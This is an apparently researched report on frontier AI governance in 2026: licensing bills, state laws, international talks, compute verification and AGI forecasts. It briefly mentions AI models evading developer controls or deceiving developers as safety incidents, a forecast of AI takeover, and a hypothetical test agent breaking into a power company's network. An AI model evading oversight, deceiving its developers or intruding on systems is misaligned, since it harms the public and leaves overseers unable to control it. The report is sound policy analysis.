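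Hashim and colleagues still consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally as well as before release, which matters because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company that built it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Some companies have also proposed limits on the pace of progress, but SAFE is the first of these bills to let a regulator set them.

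Who does the testing affects how long licensing takes to set up. SAFE would need enough government evaluators to work inside every frontier developer, and even Britain's small testing team took more than a year to assemble. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on outside organisations, which could hire more freely, but someone would have to check that they are competent and independent.

The July version of FRONTIER gave that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the testing organisations. It allowed the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and the licensing of testers, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Even the fastest rule in the Government Accountability Office's sample took about a year, and a new office still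 hiring its first lawyers would probably miss a 180-day deadline.

### A narrower bill and an outright ban

Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the bill, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

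The July FRONTIER bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the catastrophic risks that developers must manage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Anthropic's draft uses them as a condition that officials must meet before they can stop a release, and it adds the word "imminent". Under that draft, a regulator might believe that a model will help someone build a weapon within two years and still be unable to stop its release.

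*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also have required the government to prove its case in court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The June export controls support that argument, since officials took two models offline without first going to a judge. But court review would also protect developers from a president who used safety as a pretext, and the June controls offered no such protection in advance. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides some state laws.

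Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going much further and banning superintelligence. Under a ban, the government would not have to decide what makes a superintelligent system safe, because nobody could apply to build one. Much of the technical work would remain, since officials would still need a legal definition of superintelligence and a way to detect when a developer is approaching it.

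### When would the SAFE AI Act take effect?

Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029, more than five and a half years after Altman's hearing and just over two years after the sponsors published their outline.

Enactment in mid-2027 is a fairly hopeful assumption. When the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its unfinished bills will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They would then have six months to get the bill through committees and both chambers. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help because they lead all three bills. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each month of delay in enactment would push the application date back by a month.

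The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". So from mid-2027 to the end of 2028, the Secretary could stop a model but probably couldn't yet require its developer to admit government evaluators or meet federal standards.

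Suppose a developer finishes a model in March 2028 that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the company discovers this and tells the government, the Secretary can order it to stop. But if the company never runs the right test, the Secretary may not find out, because the evaluators who would have run it don't arrive until 2029. Until then, officials would depend on voluntary testing, the Super Intelligence Force's reporting system, and what state law requires companies to disclose.

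*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI post for corporate risk managers, argues that an emergency power works only if officials know what evidence should trigger it and somebody has tested the shutdown procedure. The Commerce Department could start on both before the 18 months were over.

Hashim and colleagues call the delay SAFE's biggest problem. Yet the regulator may need longer than that to write the standards. If it started on 1 July 2027 and took the usual two and a half to four years for an important rule, it would finish between January 2030 and July 2031. In that case, developers would be legally required to meet standards that did not yet exist. The EU avoided this problem by postponing its high-risk rules, and CAISI could avoid it by issuing a short interim standard first. The EU's experts wrote their code for general-purpose models in about ten months,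 so the regulator could meet a January 2029 deadline if Congress allows it to start with something similar.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two American states have already enacted laws on advanced AI, which Congress is still trying to do, but the state laws are much weaker than licensing. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, to report on new models when they release them, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

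SB 53 began to apply three months after it was enacted, but it was California's second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed SB 53. Almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53's duties became binding.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025 and the legislature passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after the bill was introduced.

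Neither state can refuse permission to release a model, so neither had to decide what makes a model safe or hire examiners before its law could apply. A developer writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for failing to publish or follow that plan. A state that wants to license models would probably need at least two years, unless it adopts somebody else's tests.

The state laws have still helped federal legislators, who can save time by copying definitions that two legislatures have already argued over. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft of the federal bill, unlike both state laws, did not require the deaths or damage in a catastrophic risk to arise from a single incident, and did not count a model deceiving its developer as a safety incident. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER bill included both provisions.

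In June 2026, a frontier developer's policy blueprint proposed that Congress write the California and New York laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). That would be quick, but it would lock in disclosure as the national standard just as some states consider requiring more than disclosure. On 18 November, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards set by the state, which would be a step closer to licensing.

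### China and Britain

China regulated chatbots far faster than any American government. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final version in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August, after receiving official approval.

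China's system is formally one of assessment and registration, but it works as a licence because the government can keep a product from the public. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls it a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. The institute warns that pre-release vetting by the White House could quickly come to resemble the Chinese system, because a president who can hold up a company's revenue can demand other favours.

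The regulator could act within four months because it didn't need a new statute. It already had powers under China's cybersecurity and data laws, and it had been registering recommendation algorithms since 2022. The American aviation and drug regulators had similar head starts. The Chinese measures mainly regulate content, particularly political content, and do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without passing this assessment, which is the case that most worries supporters of frontier licensing.

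China has also been slow when it has wanted a new statute. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its list of planned legislation, but more than three years later China still has no such law.

| Rule | First published version | Final adoption | Application | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
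| California's SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| SAFE AI Act, if enacted in mid-2027 | November 2026 | July 2027 | January 2029 | 25 months |

On these assumptions, SAFE would take only slightly longer than the state laws, though it would require far more of its regulator. The last row does not count the three and a half years between Altman's testimony and the outline, and it includes an enactment that may not happen.

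Britain's AI Security Institute has testers, but no law requires developers to cooperate with them. Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Its government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

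## How far has international coordination on AI got?

Governments have signed joint statements about advanced AI since November 2023. None of these requires a developer to get permission for a frontier model or lets one country inspect another's data centres. One AI treaty has been opened for signature, the United Nations has two new bodies, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Researchers have outlined how inspectors could check a limit on AI training, but some of the equipment has not been built or fully tested.

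### Summits and testing institutes

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and said they would study the risks together, but accepted no legal duties. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads.

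At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and to hold back a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The third, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on investment and access, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India hosted the fourth in February 2026. Holding four summits in 27 months is quick for diplomacy, but governments didn't use any of them to negotiate a binding text.

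The testing institutes have done more practical work. Governments announced in Seoul that they wanted to connect their institutes, and the new network first met in San Francisco six months later. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Commission. The members compare methods and run joint tests. This could save time later, because a licensing authority needs tests that other countries accept. But China was not a founding member, and no member has to share a model or a test result.

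### The Council of Europe convention

The only AI treaty so far comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Negotiations took about two years, and the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. The treaty enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In its first year it gained more than a dozen signatures but no ratifications.

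Parties to the convention must make sure their public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must also address the risks from private companies, but they can choose how. They can exempt their national security work, and the convention doesn't cover national defence. It has no inspectors and sets no limit on training or releasing a model.

In the past, governments have quickly signed agreements that committed them to little, and this convention fits that pattern. Its slow ratification is more discouraging, because a treaty limiting frontier models would require legislatures to approve far larger commitments.

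### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on how to govern it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the European Union's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI.

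That two-day meeting came about 21 months after the compact, and neither body can tell a government or a company what to do. The panel could still shorten a later negotiation if it gives governments an agreed account of the risks, as scientists did for the ozone layer.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). The campaign's text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, warns that people will find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI in the coming years. The deadline gave governments 15 months, and with less than four weeks left, they have no such agreement.

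### One week in September 2026

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its three requests. The signatories want AI companies to test models before launch and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess them. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

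These leaders are asking for something close to licensing and to an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and Norway. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The statement is not binding, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. But the signatories don't need the US government's consent to require tests for models sold in their own countries. Canada or Australia could start drafting such a law now, and the EU already has powers over general-purpose models.

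President Trump told the UN General Assembly on the same day that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said his country was well ahead of China and that he would not stifle the technology's growth.

The next day, Bengio briefed the UN Security Council with the heads of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, the company hacked in July. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals.

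All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Delangue wanted companies to hand over full records of what an AI agent did. Governments could probably arrange incident reporting sooner than anything else on the list, because it doesn't require them to decide in advance what makes a model safe.

Altman and Amodei also wanted common standards for testing frontier models. These would take about three years even at ISO's usual pace. Amodei's suggestions went furthest towards a treaty. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states assess frontier models and check that others are keeping their commitments. A ban on AI-designed bioweapons would be easy to sign, since most countries have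 already given up biological weapons, but very hard to check, as the Soviet programme showed.

Altman and Amodei told the Council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called to "pace the frontier". A company can favour slowing down but not want to do it alone, which is one reason to involve governments.

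### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series of meetings followed. They discussed AI again in September 2026, at trade talks before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

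The White House published the results of the visit on 25 September. The two countries would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would open a channel for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but China's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called the talks an AI dialogue. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating about systems far beyond human ability.

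CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to take up AI. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain next chairs the G20, but he would first have to persuade the United States.

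The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two countries have agreed on. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow opened that line in August 1963, ten weeks after signing the agreement to install it. More than seven weeks after the September summit, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

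Agreeing on which incidents to report is probably harder than agreeing on staffing. Suppose an AI agent under test at a Chinese laboratory breaks into the network of an American power company, and Chinese officials find out first. They could call Washington and admit that a Chinese system caused the intrusion, or wait and risk American investigators tracing it to China and taking it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and said the countries lacked shared criteria for raising an alert, according to EconoTimes. Moscow and Washington could install their hotline without such criteria because their leaders would decide when to use it.

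### Did the November exchange take place?

The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline. It is less clear whether their officials did the detailed work Washington had promised. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for this exchange. The reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the leaders but mention no session on testing.

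BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". It also reports that he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI.

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. He told CNBC, a business news channel, that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions. An AI system that chose targets for a single small drone might comply with the second version but not the first.

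China's official account is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, but it includes no pledge about military decisions. The leaders may well have agreed on more than the account records, but when two governments describe an understanding differently, it is hard to accuse either of breaking it.

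Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

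### Thirteen years to start drafting

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, have taken longer. In November 2013, the parties to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons agreed to discuss the subject. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, from the Science Diplomat. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

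If the experts finish on time, governments could adopt the text as a binding protocol in November 2028. The last two protocols to the same convention, on blinding lasers and on explosives left behind after wars, each took almost three years to enter into force after adoption. At that pace, the new rules would bind their first parties in the second half of 2031, about 18 years after governments agreed to talk.

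The talks were slow partly because they ran by consensus, so a single military power could block a decision. The US and China could move faster by negotiating directly with each other. But they would still have the same reason to block an agreement, since governments don't like to give up a weapon that a rival might keep, and many officials now see frontier AI the same way.

| Effort | Counted from | Counted to | Time taken | Duty created so far |
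|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Seoul statement, May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Start of negotiations, 2022 | Opening for signature, September 2024 | About 2 years | For states that ratify, once it is in force |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | About 21 months | None |
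| US-China incident channel | First official AI talks, May 2024 | Agreement to set it up, September 2026 | 2 years 4 months | A political promise to give warning, with no published threshold |
| Autonomous weapons rules | Agreement to hold talks, November 2013 | Decision to start developing rules, November 2026 | 13 years | None |

None of these efforts constrains a frontier developer yet, and experts don't seem to expect that soon. In a December 2025 Delphi survey, where experts answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's views, they thought strong global governance of AI by 2030 was far more desirable than likely. The events of 2026 might have made some of them more hopeful, though Trump's speech to the UN probably didn't have that effect.

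### What inspectors would check

Most proposals for verifying a limit on frontier AI start with computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so chips are easier to track than ideas, which researchers can hide, or models, which they can copy onto a disk. Inspectors would therefore want to know where the chips are and what data centres are using them for.

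The amount of computing that an agreement allows affects how hard this is. Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use since 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second in the usual format for training, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, would then take

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. A developer could finish in 90 days with roughly 32,000 chips. With their servers and cooling they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. A site like that is hard to hide from satellites or from the company that supplies its power.

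*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much lower limit of 10^24 operations. A developer could reach that in 90 days with about 320 chips, which need no more electricity than a couple of large supermarkets. Newer chips are several times faster, so fewer would be needed. At this scale, inspectors couldn't rely on spotting buildings from above and would have to track the chips themselves. The proposal would require even small groups of chips to be moved into monitored facilities.

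Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to check what the chips are running, because a data centre can lawfully run many kinds of program. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this. During training, each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model, and the developer would keep the data and settings used between fingerprints. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch, chosen at random, and see whether the result matched the next fingerprint. If the developer had secretly trained something else, it wouldn't match. Rerunning a few short stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

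*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The methods overlap so that if a government defeats one, another can still catch it. The paper concludes that states could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but only after significant progress on the research problems it lists. It covers operations that use thousands of high-end chips, which would leave out the 320-chip run above.

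### What remains unsolved

Confidentiality is among the hardest problems. OpenAI would not let Chinese inspectors copy its models, and a Chinese laboratory would be just as wary of American inspectors. The inspector's test therefore has to run on equipment that both sides trust to give a true answer and reveal nothing else, but each government would suspect a device built by the other. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency faced a similar problem from 1996 to 2002, when they looked for a way to confirm that a sealed container held nuclear weapons material without exposing the weapon's design. They produced prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

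Inspectors would also struggle to tell training from ordinary use. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the good attempts. During these attempts, the chips do much the same work as when the model answers customers. A company could pass off part of a banned training run as serving customers, and an inspector would need detailed records to prove otherwise.

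Chips already in use are also hard to count, because smugglers have moved some across borders and nobody has a complete list of who owns the rest. Counting will get harder as China makes more of its own chips, since inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to the suppliers that make chips for American companies. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to set up a count while a small number of suppliers make most of the best chips.

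A limit on computing power also weakens as smaller models catch up with larger ones. The parties would have to keep lowering it, and each time inspectors would have to watch smaller sites.

### How long verification would take to prepare

The time needed to prepare inspections depends on which method the parties will trust. Inspectors could start with site visits, electricity records, satellite images and declarations of large data centres. These rely on existing technology, so two cooperative governments could probably begin within a year of deciding to. Inspectors would catch a large undeclared site but learn little about the work inside a declared one.

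Monitoring devices would take longer. Engineers have to design them, specialists from both countries have to try to break them, and technicians have to install them in working data centres without disrupting customers. Two to three years seems a reasonable guess if governments fund the work properly, though the nuclear prototypes are a reason to think this is optimistic.

Building security features into chips takes longer still. A new AI chip typically takes two or three years to get from design to mass production, and older chips stay in service after that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling about every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had the security features, chips without them would provide half of the total after ten months, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30. Including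 design and production, it would take about five years to reach that point, and the remaining eighth could still be enough for several frontier training runs. A treaty that relied on these features would therefore need another check on older chips.

Most of the work on verification can start before anyone signs a treaty. Engineers can test monitoring devices without a UN mandate, and Guest forecasts that negotiating an agreement will take four years, which leaves time to do this work in parallel. If governments wait for a signed treaty before funding the research, the years needed for verification will be added to the years of negotiation.

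## How much time do the forecasts leave?

Guest's four years of negotiation would be quick enough if AGI were 20 years away, but far too slow if it were two. Well-informed people have made both forecasts, partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they are forecasting different things.

### Current forecasts

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. As a test, he suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In June he had said three to five years, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*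 (2026). The latest date in his range moved from mid-2031 to late 2029 in four months.

On 25 November, Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, so it wouldn't have to match exceptional people such as Einstein.

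OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" sooner. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters thought this would probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

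Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The remark contains no percentage, and people might reasonably call even a 10% chance of a takeover high.

The longest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) said 2047. Without that assumption, anyone who thinks it might not happen this century would give a later median date.

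Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fall in between. Its long-running AGI question requires one system to pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and coding problems, and assemble a complicated model car. In 2025 the median forecast was in the early 2030s, but that was before most of the evidence discussed below.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
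| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | At most 13 months |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 | At most 13 months |
| OpenAI (a goal) | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | 15 months |
| Demis Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | 22 to 34 months |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" by November 2029 | At most 35 months |
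| Superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | About 20 years |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | Median 2050 | About 23 years |

### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from their milestones. An AI could run experiments better than anyone at OpenAI and still be worse than a very good barrister at questioning a witness. AI Futures' milestone would then have been met, but the Forecasting Research Institute's would not, because it covers every occupation and so depends on the one where AI takes longest.

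Physical work only partly explains why the forecast dates differ. Robots matter for the Metaculus question. But the institute left out mainly physical jobs and Hassabis's definition covers only mental abilities, and their dates are about 20 years apart.

The wording of a question can also shift a forecast by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the answers should have been fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view, and is a good reason not to treat any survey median as precise.

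Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Suppose reaching some milestone would take ten more years at the old pace. If AI permanently doubles the pace, the work takes five years. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the work takes two and a half. A forecaster who expects AI to keep accelerating research in this way can agree with a sceptic about today's models and still give a much earlier date.

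Some forecasters also have an incentive to predict early dates. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and OpenAI wants to impress investors. People who think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it or campaign about its dangers, so a sample of AI insiders will lean towards early dates even if everyone in it is honest. Superforecasters have less to gain, but they may know less about the technology and tend to assume that the future will resemble the past.

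Insiders' forecasts of AI progress have recently been more accurate than outsiders'. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is one writer's scoring, over a short period in which AI did unusually well, and it can't show who is right about 2047. But it weakens the case for dismissing the company leaders' dates as marketing.

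### What METR's time horizons measure

The most influential evidence for early dates comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to attempt the tasks, and then runs each AI model on the same tasks several times. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

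A 20-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, so the model may succeed more or less often on any particular one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

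*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because its older one couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

If that pace continued, models would reach tasks worth a month of human work (about 167 hours) in September 2027. They would reach a year of work, about 2,000 hours, after

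log₂(2,000 / 27) × 3.6 ≈ 6.2 × 3.6 ≈ 22 months,

or in about October 2028. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. At one doubling every seven months, year-long tasks would have to wait until mid-2030.

The estimates are noisy, though. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) said the most important source of uncertainty was which tasks it selected, since only about 230 tasks had to cover everything from one second of work to many hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, but by March she thought that much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her January guess, although METR had changed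 the tasks in the meantime.

Doubling the length of the tasks AI can do may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, the usual assumption that each doubling is equally hard works fairly well, so this isn't a reason to expect the growth to stop.

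A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Most of them are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires this kind of judgement, which is harder to train because nobody can check the answers quickly.

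### How far behind is real work?

Companies have begun to publish data on their own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents monitored training runs well but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. The 46% success rate suggests a horizon of very roughly three hours on OpenAI's real work, about a ninth of METR's figure.

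The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's results gives almost 27 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He concludes that forecasts such as those of the AI Futures Project are based on the wrong data.

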